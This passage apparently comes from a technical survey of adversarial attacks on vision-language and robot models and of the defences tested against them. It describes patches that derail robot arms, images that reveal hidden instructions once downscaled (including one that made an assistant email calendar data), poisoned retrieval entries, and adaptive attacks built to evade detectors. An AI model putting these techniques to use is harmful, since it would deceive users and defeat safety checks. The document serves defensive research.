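The first term makes the model look for the object in the wrong place, and the second makes the arm swerve. After watching 10 frames, the attacker caused failure in 33.4% to 83.2% of attempts, depending on the task group. After 40 frames, the range was 71.7% to 89.7%.

These rates count every failed task, including those the robot would have failed anyway. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) is more useful because it also reports failure rates without the attack. OpenVLA failed 86.0% of the time with the adversarial patch, which was made without access to the model's weights, compared with 39.5% with a harmless patch and 23.5% with no patch. The computed pattern therefore accounts for about 46.5 of the 86 percentage points.

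Several papers report results for "physical" patches that appear to have been placed inside a simulated scene rather than printed. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), for example, a patch computed on one version of OpenVLA reduced another version's task success from 98.25% to 5.75% when pasted straight onto the camera image, but only to 40.25% in the "physical" setting. The weaker effect, even without printing, suggests that results for pasted patches overstate the threat.

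Fewer trials have used real robots. Wang, Han and colleagues report that their patch also markedly reduced task success on physical robots. In a demonstration for *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a robot arm was putting a slice of bread in a basket when the researchers held a printed patch in front of its camera. The arm moved to the position they had chosen and stopped. It resumed when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back.

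A robot's joint sensors measure where its arm is, and a patch can't alter those measurements. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a defence that compares them with the camera view. One of the attacks it considers adds a phantom second arm to the picture. The joint sensors don't measure other objects, so the check may be less effective against a patch that makes the model mistake a plate for a bowl. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes another approach, which fine-tunes the image encoder on attacked pictures.

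### Pictures that change when a system shrinks them

Many services shrink large pictures before giving them to a model. An attacker can design a picture that looks harmless at full size but contains a readable message once the service has shrunk it. If $x$ is the harmless picture, $D$ the shrinking method and $z$ the small picture the attacker wants the model to receive, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|^2\quad\text{subject to } D(x')\approx z$$

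The simplest method shrinks an image by keeping one pixel from each block of 4 × 4 and discarding the other 15. If the kept pixel has a brightness of 220 and the others have 20, the block's average brightness is 32.5. A person sees a slightly uneven dark area, but the model receives a bright pixel. A message made of such pixels appears only in the small version. Common methods combine several pixels but often give some much more weight than others, so the attacker can concentrate the changes on those pixels.

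The security company Trail of Bits (2025), in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, used image scaling to attack Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. A user uploaded a picture that looked harmless, and the hidden message made the assistant email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The attack depended on a setting that let a connected tool act without asking for confirmation. Hidden messages also worked on other products, including Google Assistant on a phone and Gemini's website. Vertex AI Studio made the problem worse by showing the user the full-size picture while the model received the scaled-down version.

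The attacker can also refine the picture using the model's replies. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) report that this succeeded 84.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1% for pictures prepared without feedback.

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) uses a stricter test of success. The model must fail to recover the message at 512 × 512 pixels but recover it at 64 × 64. This rules out messages the model can read at both sizes, but it doesn't show that a person would miss the ones that pass. Many systems don't shrink images as far as 64 × 64, so the paper also tests larger sizes.

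Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If a service must shrink images, it should show users exactly what the model receives. A preview helps little when nobody is watching, but an automated system could run the model on both the original and the shrunken image and raise an alarm if the descriptions differ. The most general protection is to require confirmation before text in an image can lead to a sensitive action, because this works however the text got there.

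### Agents that act on what is on the screen

An agent that browses the web by looking at screenshots can encounter a manipulated picture without anyone uploading it to the agent. In 2024, Chen Henry Wu and colleagues altered one picture on a web page, such as a seller's product photograph. Faint perturbations to less than 5% of the page's pixels made agents pursue the attacker's goal in up to 67% of attempts.

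Attacks that use visible content can work too. In the same year, Yanzhe Zhang, Tao Yu and Diyi Yang added pop-ups to two standard tests of computer agents. The agents clicked on the pop-ups 86% of the time on average, and their task success fell by 47%. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups did not solve the problem. These results come from 2024 models, so they don't establish how often current agents would fail.

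The two measures capture different kinds of harm. An agent could click a malicious link and still complete its task, so task success alone would not reveal the attack. An agent could also fail its task because a pop-up covered the button it needed, without doing anything the attacker wanted.

### Poisoned entries in a retrieval database

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedEye*, showed that an attacker who can add to a retrieval database may need only one image-text pair. For the attack to work, the system must retrieve that pair for the target question, and the model must then give the attacker's answer.

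Suppose the system retrieves the $k$ entries most similar to the question. If $s(q,e)$ is the similarity between the question $q$ and an entry $e$, $s_k$ the similarity of the $k$-th best genuine entry, and $R$ the set of retrieved entries, a poisoned entry $e'$ must satisfy

$$s(q,e')>s_k\quad\text{and}\quad M(q,R)=y^*\ \text{ with } e'\in R$$

Suppose a user photographs a bridge and asks when it opened. The system retrieves three entries, and the best genuine ones have similarities of 0.72, 0.70 and 0.66. To be retrieved, a poisoned entry needs a similarity above 0.66, which a photograph of the same bridge might achieve. Its text can then give a false date. The attack needs both a matching picture and a convincing false date, because an entry with an unrelated picture might never reach the model, and vague text would not change the answer.

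*PoisonedEye* reports that one entry changed the answer to a chosen question in tests with several question sets, retrievers and generative VLMs. A second version of the attack targets a class of questions, so the attacker doesn't have to predict the exact picture a user will submit.

Later attacks put the false information in different places. *Vis-Poison* (2026) puts it only in the image, so a filter that reads only the text would find nothing wrong. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) alters only the image's caption. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) attacks systems that store document pages as pictures. A single poisoned page could mislead these systems, but they resisted when an attacker without access to the models tried to make one page affect every question. This is harder because the page has to be similar to questions on unrelated subjects.

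A filter that examines the entries themselves may struggle to find the poison, because a well-made poisoned entry has to resemble genuine ones to be retrieved. The resulting errors can also be hard to notice. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that their attack consistently produced medical answers that were wrong but clinically plausible.

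*Hidden in the Metadata* tests rephrasing the question before the search, a defense meant to defeat poisoned entries fitted to one exact wording. But a good retriever gives similar embeddings to different phrasings of the same question, so the poisoned entry may still rank near the top.

A system that checks where entries come from doesn't need to recognise false content. A hospital could accept entries only from named staff and record who added each one. It could also require two independent sources to agree before the model relies on a claim. In the bridge example, one false date would then conflict with two genuine ones, but an attacker who could add three entries might replace all the genuine results. Counting sources instead of entries would prevent this, unless the attacker can pose as several sources.

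## Trials of detectors and robust encoders for altered inputs

A hospital can control who adds entries to its database, but many systems have to accept pictures from strangers. Developers of these systems can try to detect and refuse altered pictures, or to make the model answer correctly despite the alteration. A detector needs some measurable difference between altered and clean pictures, and researchers have looked for one in the model's captions, its attention, the stability of its answers and its internal activations.

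### Redrawing the picture from its caption

If a perturbation makes a model describe a monkey as a baseball player, a picture drawn from that description will show a baseball player. Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, detect attacks by this mismatch. A text-to-image generator turns the model's caption into a new picture $x'$, and $n$ image encoders compare it with the original $x$:

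$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\cos\big(g_k(x),\,g_k(x')\big)$$

The detector raises an alarm if this average falls below a threshold.

With BLIP-2 captions and a ResNet-50 encoder, the average similarity between pictures and their redrawn versions was 0.71 for clean pictures and 0.44 for attacked ones. But the two groups overlapped. One clean picture scored 0.15, perhaps because the caption left out most of the picture's content, and one attacked picture scored 0.83.

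Using five encoders together, MirrorCheck caught 78% to 91% of attacked pictures across four victim models and flagged about 9% to 22% of clean ones. It did worse on MiniGPT-4, where its accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures was at most 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A simpler check, comparing the picture directly with the caption using CLIP, was only 51% to 62% accurate, probably because many attacks move the picture's embedding towards the false caption, so the two still match. Redrawing can fail for a similar reason if the defender uses the attacker's encoder. In one test on UniDiffuser, a single encoder detected only 37% of attacked pictures and flagged 64% of clean ones. That encoder probably gave both the attacked pictures and the redrawn ones embeddings close to the attacker's target.

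The check takes about 15 seconds per picture: 0.2 for the caption, 5 for generating the new picture and 10 for the comparison. Fares and colleagues report that cutting the generator's steps from 50 to 10 reduces the total to 1.2 seconds. However, fewer steps would shorten only the generation, from 5 seconds to about 1, so the 1.2-second figure seems to leave out the comparison.

MirrorCheck is also likely to miss small but important errors. If a model calls a red traffic light green, the redrawn street will look much like the original apart from the light.

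### Attention on an irrelevant question

In *PIP*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ask the model an unrelated question about every picture, such as "Is there a clock?", and ignore the answer. They record how much the model attends to each part of the picture as it produces the first word of its reply. In InstructBLIP, the main model they tested, the language model has 32 layers and receives each picture as 32 vectors. They keep only the largest attention value for each layer and vector, which gives 1,024 numbers.

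A support vector machine then learns to separate the attention patterns of 5,000 clean pictures from those of the same pictures after an attack. Yes-or-no questions suit this method because they produce more regular attention on clean pictures than questions about numbers or other details do.

On photographs from COCO, the source of the training pictures, PIP caught 96.5% of attacks with a budget of 8/255 and flagged 1% of clean pictures. On ImageNet photographs it caught 93.8% and flagged 10%. The paper also reports a 10% false-positive rate on COCO when the attack targets only the image encoder. This is probably a copying error, because the COCO result is identical to the ImageNet one in every column. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the change of attack, but a detector's response to a clean picture doesn't depend on how other pictures were attacked. The detector's other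 results all imply false-positive rates of about 1% on COCO and 10% on ImageNet, which suggests that unfamiliar photographs cause the false alarms.

Asking two more irrelevant questions and raising an alarm only if all three responses look suspicious reduced the false positive rate on ImageNet to 5.7%, but it also lowered the detection rate to 90.3%. The first question requires one extra run of the model for every picture, but the other two are needed only for pictures that the first one flags.

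PIP's detection rate depends heavily on the size of the perturbation. After training on attacks at 8/255, it caught 98.5% of attacks at 16/255, 82.8% at 4/255 and 38.2% at 2/255. An attacker could therefore evade PIP most of the time by using a smaller perturbation, without knowing anything about the detector. Schlarmann and Hein's attack on OpenFlamingo ruined most captions with a perturbation of only 1/255.

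### Answers that change when the picture does

An adversarial perturbation may stop working if someone crops, blurs or recolours the picture, but the correct answer should change little. JailGuard, a 2023 detector, makes several altered copies of a picture, asks the model about each, and flags the picture if the answers differ too much.

JailGuard performed very differently in two comparisons. In tests by Fares and colleagues, where most of the attacks caused false captions or answers, it was 79% to 89% accurate. In *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested it on pictures computed to draw out harmful replies, and it was only 46% to 58% accurate. Their figures imply that it flagged 42% to 68% of the clean pictures. A model's replies to a provocative request may vary widely even when the picture is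 unaltered, whereas its captions for an ordinary photograph vary less. Both teams were comparing JailGuard with their own method.

Detectors can compare the embeddings of CLIP-type models, which don't write answers. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) make three copies of a picture by slightly shifting it, blurring it or changing its contrast, and measure how far its embedding moves. They also compare the picture with a fixed set of general prompts unrelated to the classes the model has to recognise.

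If $s_i$ is the picture's similarity to prompt $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is above zero only for prompts with related meanings, one of their measures is

$$\sum_{i<j}A_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)^2$$

Suppose "a dog" and "a puppy" are linked with a weight of 1 and have similarities of 0.30 and 0.28. The pair adds 0.0004 to the sum. If an attack lowers the similarity to "a dog" to 0.16 but leaves "a puppy" at 0.28, the pair adds 0.0144, or 36 times as much. The full detector feeds 43 such measurements into a small neural network.

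In a test with one CLIP-type model and PGD attacks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the detector caught 92.9% of attacked pictures at a 5% false-positive rate. It caught 74.1% when it used only the statistics on broad groups of prompts. Adding the links between prompts raised this to 84.0%, and adding the altered copies instead raised it to 88.3%.

The AUC was between 0.91 and nearly 1 for all 45 combinations of dataset, model and attack, and stayed above 0.90 when the detector was trained only on PGD attacks. Most of the attacks used perturbation budgets of about 8/255 or 10/255, so these tests don't show whether the detector shares PIP's weakness against smaller changes. A much simpler detector, based on the model's confidence in its top class, did better in 6 of the 15 combinations on Tiny-ImageNet, but its AUC fell as low as 0.58 on another dataset.

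The full check took about 30 milliseconds per picture on a data-centre GPU, compared with 6 for the confidence check. Running the image encoder four times took up most of that time.

### A direction in the hidden activations

NEARSIDE, the detector that Huang and colleagues propose, takes the model's activations in the language model's last layer, at the final word-piece of the input. If $E_i^{adv}$ and $E_i$ are the activations for attacked and clean versions of the same example, the average difference over $n$ examples is

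$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(E_i^{adv}-E_i\big)$$

The detector measures how far a new input's activations lie along $d$ and compares the result with a threshold halfway between the training averages for clean and attacked inputs. If those averages are 2 and 8, for example, the detector flags any input that scores above 5.

The table gives results on the three test sets. The false-positive rates follow from the published accuracy and detection rates, given equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs.

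| Source of the harmful text | LLaVA: attacks caught | LLaVA: clean flagged | MiniGPT-4: attacks caught | MiniGPT-4: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-rlhf | 78.2% | 9.4% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| Derogatory sentences | 88.4% | 0.4% | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| Harm-Data | 43.0% | 1.0% | 100% | 0% |

The lowest detection rate, 43.0%, was mainly due to a poorly placed threshold. Moving it would have raised the rate to 87.6%, but it would also have flagged about 7% of clean inputs. Huang and colleagues found the better threshold from the test results, which a defender wouldn't have before an attack.

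NEARSIDE took only 0.14 seconds on LLaVA because the model doesn't have to generate an answer. JailGuard and two methods that judge the finished answer took 41 to 336 times as long.

It is less clear what NEARSIDE detects. Huang and colleagues kept only examples in which the clean picture led to a harmless reply and the attacked one to a harmful reply. The direction $d$ may therefore represent the model's readiness to give a harmful answer rather than the presence of a perturbation. The detector would still be useful against jailbreaks, but it might miss a picture altered to make the model report a red light as green. Testing it on pictures altered to produce false captions would help settle this.

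### Cleaning the picture first

Instead of rejecting suspicious pictures, a system can process every picture in a way that removes perturbations. JPEG compression does this cheaply by rounding away fine detail. DiffPure removes more by adding random noise and letting an image generator reconstruct the picture. In simplified form, it first computes

$$x_{noisy}=\sqrt{a}\,x+\sqrt{1-a}\;\eta$$

where $\eta$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and $a$ sets how much of the original remains. On a scale from −1 to 1, a budget of 8/255 allows a change of 0.063. With $a=0.8$, this shrinks to 0.056, while the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.45. The noise drowns out the perturbation, but it also hides fine detail in the picture itself, and the generator has to guess what was there.

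In Wu and colleagues' captioning tests, DiffPure held up far better than JPEG compression against a prepared attacker. But it is hard to test properly because an attacker has to compute gradients through many random denoising steps. In 2023, Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim attacked purifiers of this type with better gradient estimates and found them less robust than earlier tests had suggested. Those experiments used image classifiers, so the drop in robustness may be a different size for VLMs.

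### Correcting the model as it runs

*Steering* methods adjust the model's activations instead of the picture. *Steering Away from Harm* (2024) describes one that targets jailbreaks. It starts from pictures that already work as attacks, and hides random parts of each one to find which parts make the model most likely to begin its reply with "Sure". It then hides the most influential parts and records how the activations change. If $a(x_i)$ are the activations for attack picture $i$ and $a(\bar x_i)$ those with the influential parts hidden, the steering vector combines the differences:

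$$v=\sum_i\big[a(x_i)-a(\bar x_i)\big]$$

When the model is in use, the method moves activations away from $v$ if they point in that direction. Comparing the image with a partly hidden copy helps separate the attack from the image's ordinary content. Since $v$ comes from known attack images, an attack that works through a different direction might not trigger the correction.

For CLIP-type models, Songlong Xing, Zhengyu Zhao and Nicu Sebe (2025) proposed a counterattack. They observed that a small amount of random noise moves the embedding of an attacked picture less than that of a clean one. Their defence treats this unusual stability as a warning sign, and searches for a second perturbation $\delta'$ that moves the picture away from its current embedding:

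$$\max_{\delta'}\ \|g(x+\delta')-g(x)\|\quad\text{subject to }\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The observation seems to conflict with JailGuard's premise that attacked pictures are less stable than clean ones. Both could be right, because cropping and recolouring may disrupt a perturbation that faint noise leaves intact. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector can handle either case, because its neural network learns from examples whether high or low stability is a sign of an attack.

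### Training the encoder on attacked pictures

Ye and colleagues point out that a frozen image encoder has no defence of its own. Adversarial training can provide one. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes it as adding adversarial examples to the training process. At each step, the developer attacks the current model and then trains it to give the right output despite the attack.

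Chengzhi Mao and colleagues applied this to CLIP in 2022 with a method called TeCoA, which fine-tunes the image encoder on labelled ImageNet pictures. If $t_y$ is the text for the correct class and $t_k$ that for class $k$, training minimises, averaged over the pictures,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{\cos(g(x+\delta),\,h(t_y))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(g(x+\delta),\,h(t_k))/\tau}}$$

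The inner maximum is the attack, which the developer approximates with PGD. Training against this attack raised accuracy under attack by about 31 percentage points at a perturbation budget of 1/255, averaged over ImageNet and 15 datasets that the model had not trained on.

TeCoA suits classification, but a generative VLM needs its encoder to preserve more than the class. A red car and a blue car have the same ImageNet label, so TeCoA's loss would not penalize making their embeddings identical. The projector and language model have also learned to use the original embeddings, and nothing in the loss keeps the new ones close to them.

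In 2024, Schlarmann and Hein, with Naman Deep Singh and Francesco Croce, developed FARE to solve this problem. It needs no labels or captions. With $g_0$ for the original encoder, which stays fixed, and $g$ for the copy in training, FARE minimises the average of

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|g(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\|^2$$

The perturbed image must keep the embedding that the original encoder produced for the clean image. Since the maximum is taken over perturbations that include $\delta=0$, clean images must keep their original embeddings too.

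This is why a developer can put FARE's encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the rest of the model. If the projector is a matrix $W$ that stretches any vector at most threefold, and the new embedding is within 0.1 of the old one, the language model's input changes by at most 0.3. For LLaVA, the vectors for separate image regions have to stay close to their old values, not just the summary vector.

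The table gives CIDEr scores for LLaVA-1.5 (7B)'s captions of COCO photographs, with only the encoder swapped. The attacker had the weights of the whole model, including the new encoder.

| Encoder | Clean pictures | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 |
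| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 |

At each training budget, FARE scored higher than TeCoA on both clean and attacked pictures. An attack at 4/255 still lowered the best model's score by 60% from its clean score. Many attacks on commercial models used 16/255, four times the largest budget in this training. The training also doesn't cover printed patches or misleading words written in the picture.

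### Robust training at larger scale

FARE and TeCoA fine-tune an existing encoder on ImageNet, which is far smaller than CLIP's training set of 400 million image-text pairs. Two projects from 2025 used robust encoders trained on much more data.

In *Double Visual Defense*, Zeyu Wang and colleagues trained a CLIP-type model on web-scale data, using adversarial images from the start and again during visual instruction tuning. They report that accuracy under attack on ImageNet was about 20% higher than that of the best earlier models, with gains of about 30% in captioning and 20% in question answering.

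Hashmat Shadab Malik and colleagues, in *Robust-LLaVA*, instead built generative VLMs on image classifiers that others had already trained for robustness on large datasets. Their models were on average twice as robust in captioning and 1.5 times as robust in question answering as models with earlier robust encoders.

FARE's main convenience is that its encoder works with the existing projector and language model. Both of these approaches produce an encoder with new embeddings, so the developer has to train the projector and usually the language model to use them. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps per picture also needs eleven forward and backward passes through the encoder for each update, instead of one. A large developer could do this training once and then run the finished model with no extra computation, whereas detectors and purifiers add computation to every request.

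### Attacks designed for the defence

Suppose that 1,000 different perturbations of a picture would fool a model, and that a detector catches 900 of them. An ordinary attack finds one of the 1,000 without regard to the detector, so it fails about 90% of the time. An adaptive attacker searches directly for one of the remaining 100. If $D$ is the detector's score and $\eta$ its threshold, the search becomes

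$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}_{attack}(x+\delta)+\lambda\max\big(D(x+\delta)-\eta,\ 0\big)$$

The second term is zero once the picture passes the detector, and the attacker can then concentrate on the first.

In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked ten published detectors for image classifiers and defeated them all. Several were extra neural networks trained to recognise attacked pictures. To defeat these, they treated the classifier and detector as one larger classifier with an additional class, "attacked", and searched for pictures that the combined classifier assigned to the wrong ordinary class.

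Some defences resist this search only because they make gradients hard to compute. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded result unchanged, so the gradient is zero. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner overcame this by running the real defence forwards but computing the gradient as if the rounding step had done nothing. Of the nine recent defences they examined, seven relied on making gradients hard to compute. They broke six of those completely and one partially.

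Among the VLM detectors, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's was tested against attacks that took its score into account. The table compares its AUC under ordinary and detector-aware attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change that causes a confident error, and the warping attack slightly shifts parts of the image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, aware | STL-10, ordinary | STL-10, aware |
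|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.989 | 0.824 | 0.980 | 0.860 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.996 | 0.786 | 0.982 | 0.814 |
| Warping | 0.999 | 0.769 | 0.995 | 0.841 |

For warping on CIFAR-10, the chance that a random clean picture looks more suspicious than a random attacked one rose from about 1 in 1,100 to nearly 1 in 4. The two experiments may also differ in other details, such as the exact encoder, which could explain some of the increase. Four older detectors, which look for unusual embeddings, did worse against aware attacks, with average AUCs between 0.65 and 0.75.

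Fares and colleagues tested MirrorCheck against two adaptive attacks and got conflicting results. An attacker can't compute gradients through a written caption, so the researchers trained a small network to connect the captioning model's internal state directly to the image generator. In the first test, the defender chose encoders at random and added slight noise to their weights. Detection accuracy was above 98% with seven or more encoders, but the test used only ten pairs of pictures and targets. Even if a detector catches all ten attacks, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%. A poor connecting network would also make the attack fail, regardless of the defence.

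The second attack also moved the picture towards one drawn from the target caption. When the defender used one encoder that the attacker knew, detection accuracy was 55%, barely better than guessing. With five known encoders it was 75%, or 85% with noise added to their weights. Detection was generally more accurate when the attacker didn't know all the encoders, so part of MirrorCheck's protection comes from keeping the choice of encoders secret. Evading MirrorCheck also made the attacker's captions less similar to the intended ones.

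The original PIP paper reports no adaptive test, and there is reason to doubt that PIP would do well in one. A simplified version using only two of the 1,024 attention values still caught 90% of attacks, though it also flagged 15% of clean pictures. An attacker with the model's weights might therefore need to alter only a few attention values to evade detection.

The main trials of NEARSIDE also used fixed attacks. An adaptive attacker would have to keep thousands of activations below a threshold along only one direction. That should be easy unless a harmful reply requires movement along that direction, as Huang and colleagues' reasoning suggests it does. In that case, evading the detector would also weaken the attack.

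Robust encoders are simpler to test because they have no separate detector to evade and no random step to average over, so running PGD on the finished model already attacks the defence. A longer search could still lower the scores in the LLaVA table, but those scores are much better evidence than a detection rate measured on images that were not designed to evade the detector.

### The cost to ordinary users

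A detector with a 10% false-positive rate refuses one clean picture in ten and leaves the model's answers to the others unchanged, whereas FARE refuses none but makes the model slightly worse on all of them. Trained at 4/255, FARE reduced LLaVA's caption score on clean pictures by 11%. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 68.3% on general questions about pictures and from 37.1% to 27.6% on questions about written text. Reading probably suffers more because it depends on small details, and an encoder trained to ignore small changes will also miss some of those details. A developer might accept this loss in a service that describes holiday photographs but not in one that reads medicine labels.

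A system can limit the damage to clean pictures by treating only the pictures that a detector flags. Huang and colleagues suggest purifying these with a diffusion model instead of refusing them. At a false-positive rate of 10%, nine in ten clean pictures would keep their full quality, and the model would still give an answer for the tenth. But an attacker who evades the detector reaches the undefended model, so the combination is no more secure than the detector. Using a robust encoder for every picture avoids that weakness but makes answers worse for everyone.

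## What has been proved about attacks and defences

Most defences are supported only by tests, but a few have proofs. The main guarantees assume a limit on how much a picture is altered or, for poisoning, on how many examples are poisoned.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier's answer for a picture with its most common answer across many noisy copies, each made by adding random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. A small perturbation may change the classifier's answer for a single picture, but it barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't much change how often the classifier gives each answer across them.

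Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how large a change the vote can withstand. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, no change shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the outcome. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, which is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 90% of the copies are labelled "dog", the radius $R$ is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64.

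The proof considers the worst classifier that would give this vote share, which turns out to have a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change $\delta$. The change then reduces the share for "dog" to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, a change of length 0.3 lowers the share from 90% to 75%, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%, a tie. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it holds for a network of any size. In practice, the defender samples some of the copies and uses a statistical lower bound for $p$, which leaves a small chance, often set at 0.1%, that the certificate is wrong.

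### How small the guaranteed changes are

Most attack studies limit the change to each pixel value separately, whereas the guarantee from smoothing covers any change whose total Euclidean length is below a given radius. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, a change of 8/255 to each of the 150,528 values has a length of 12.2. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results for ImageNet classifiers. The last column converts each radius into the change an attacker could make to every value at once, in levels out of 255.

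| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct with no attack | Change to every value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.33 levels |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.66 levels |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 1.3 levels |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 2.0 levels |

More noise allows a larger radius but obscures the picture. Even if all 100,000 sampled copies got the same label, the radius would be only about 3.8 times $\sigma$. Certifying a length of 12.2 would therefore require noise with a standard deviation of 3.2, over three times the range from black to white. Patches are also too large to certify, since a 20 × 20 patch that changes each value by half the range has a length of about 17.

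An attack just outside the radius may fail. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote share alone, but a particular network may be more robust than the worst case. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a notable gap between certified robustness and the robustness measured in tests.

### Smoothing CLIP-type models

Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, applied randomized smoothing to CLIP and OpenCLIP without retraining them. Certified accuracy fell considerably as they added noise, because the models had learned from clean images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) likewise notes that smoothing usually needs a model trained on noisy images to give useful certificates.

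Nirala and colleagues measured most of their certified radii after CLIP's preprocessing, which divides pixel values by about 0.27, so a radius of 0.5 on that scale is about 0.13 on the original scale. They acknowledge that CLIP's certified robustness is quite limited when measured on the original picture.

Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 noisy copies took about 67 seconds. Nirala and colleagues stored the copies' embeddings, which don't depend on how the class names are worded, so certifying the same picture again with different wording took 1.44 seconds. This wouldn't help a service that receives a new picture with every request. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures in the standard way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

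Another option is to certify the embedding itself. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the embeddings of the noisy copies. Let $c$ be the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the noisy copies and that of the clean picture, and let $s=(1+c)/2$. After any change of length at most $\epsilon$, the averaged embedding has a similarity to the original of at least

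$$2\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(s)-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\Big)-1$$

provided that this is positive. If $c$ is 0.8 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, a change of length 0.3 leaves a similarity of at least 0.5. To make embeddings steadier under noise, Xia and colleagues add a small denoising network before the encoder and a correction network after it, and leave the encoder's weights alone.

For a CLIP-type model, this bound can guarantee which class name is nearest, but it doesn't guarantee the text a generative VLM produces, because a language model may produce different text from two fairly similar embeddings. Xia and colleagues therefore also tested generative models against specific white-box attacks, which provides evidence of robustness but not proof.

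### Voting when the answer is a sentence

A majority vote requires matching answers, and free-text answers rarely match word for word. "A dog on the grass" and "a dog is standing on grass" would count as votes for different classes. A vocabulary of 32,000 word-pieces allows about $10^{45}$ answers of ten pieces, so almost every noisy copy could produce a different answer. No answer would then get a majority, even if every answer mentioned a dog.

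*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by grouping the answers into classes before counting them. A second language model can judge whether each answer is harmful or harmless, or whether two answers mean the same thing. For a robot with a fixed list of actions, each action is a class.

The judge can make mistakes. Suppose there are two classes and the judge puts each answer in the wrong one with probability $e$. If it assigns a share $q$ of the answers to the winning class, the true share is

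$$p=\frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

Here $q$ is the share of answers the judge calls harmless, $p$ is the share that are harmless, and $e$ is the judge's error rate. If $q$ is 90% and $e$ is 5%, $p$ is 94%. Seferis and colleagues prove that for any $e$ below one half, a lower bound above 50% for $q$ is also a lower bound for $p$. The proof assumes that the judge is as likely to mistake a harmful answer for harmless as the reverse. If 60% of the answers are harmful, and the judge mistakes 40% of those for harmless but never makes the opposite error, it will call 64% of all answers harmless. The certificate would then guarantee that the judge calls most answers harmless, although most are harmful.

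The experiments tested LLaVA-1.6 on harmful requests accompanied by a picture, with $\sigma$ at 0.5 and Gemma 2 as the judge. The average certified radius with 100 noisy copies was about half that with 10,000. This is close to the statistical limit, since even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 0.75 with 100 copies, compared with 1.60 with 10,000. On four data-centre GPUs, certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000. One of the four example requests could not be certified as safe because most of the replies were harmful.

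A radius of 1.60 is barely more than 1.52, the length of a 1/255 change to every value in a 224 × 224 picture. Schlarmann and Hein's captioning attack worked with changes no larger than that. The guarantee also covers only changes to the picture, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who rewords the question.

### Splitting the training data

A different kind of vote can provide a guarantee against poisoning. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into separate parts, train one classifier on each, and use the majority answer. A hash of each example's content determines which part it goes into, so adding an example doesn't move any others. One added example can therefore affect only one classifier.

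Changing a classifier's vote takes one vote from the leading class and may give it to the runner-up. If these classes have $n_A$ and $n_B$ votes, $r$ added or deleted examples can't change the answer as long as

$$2r<n_A-n_B$$

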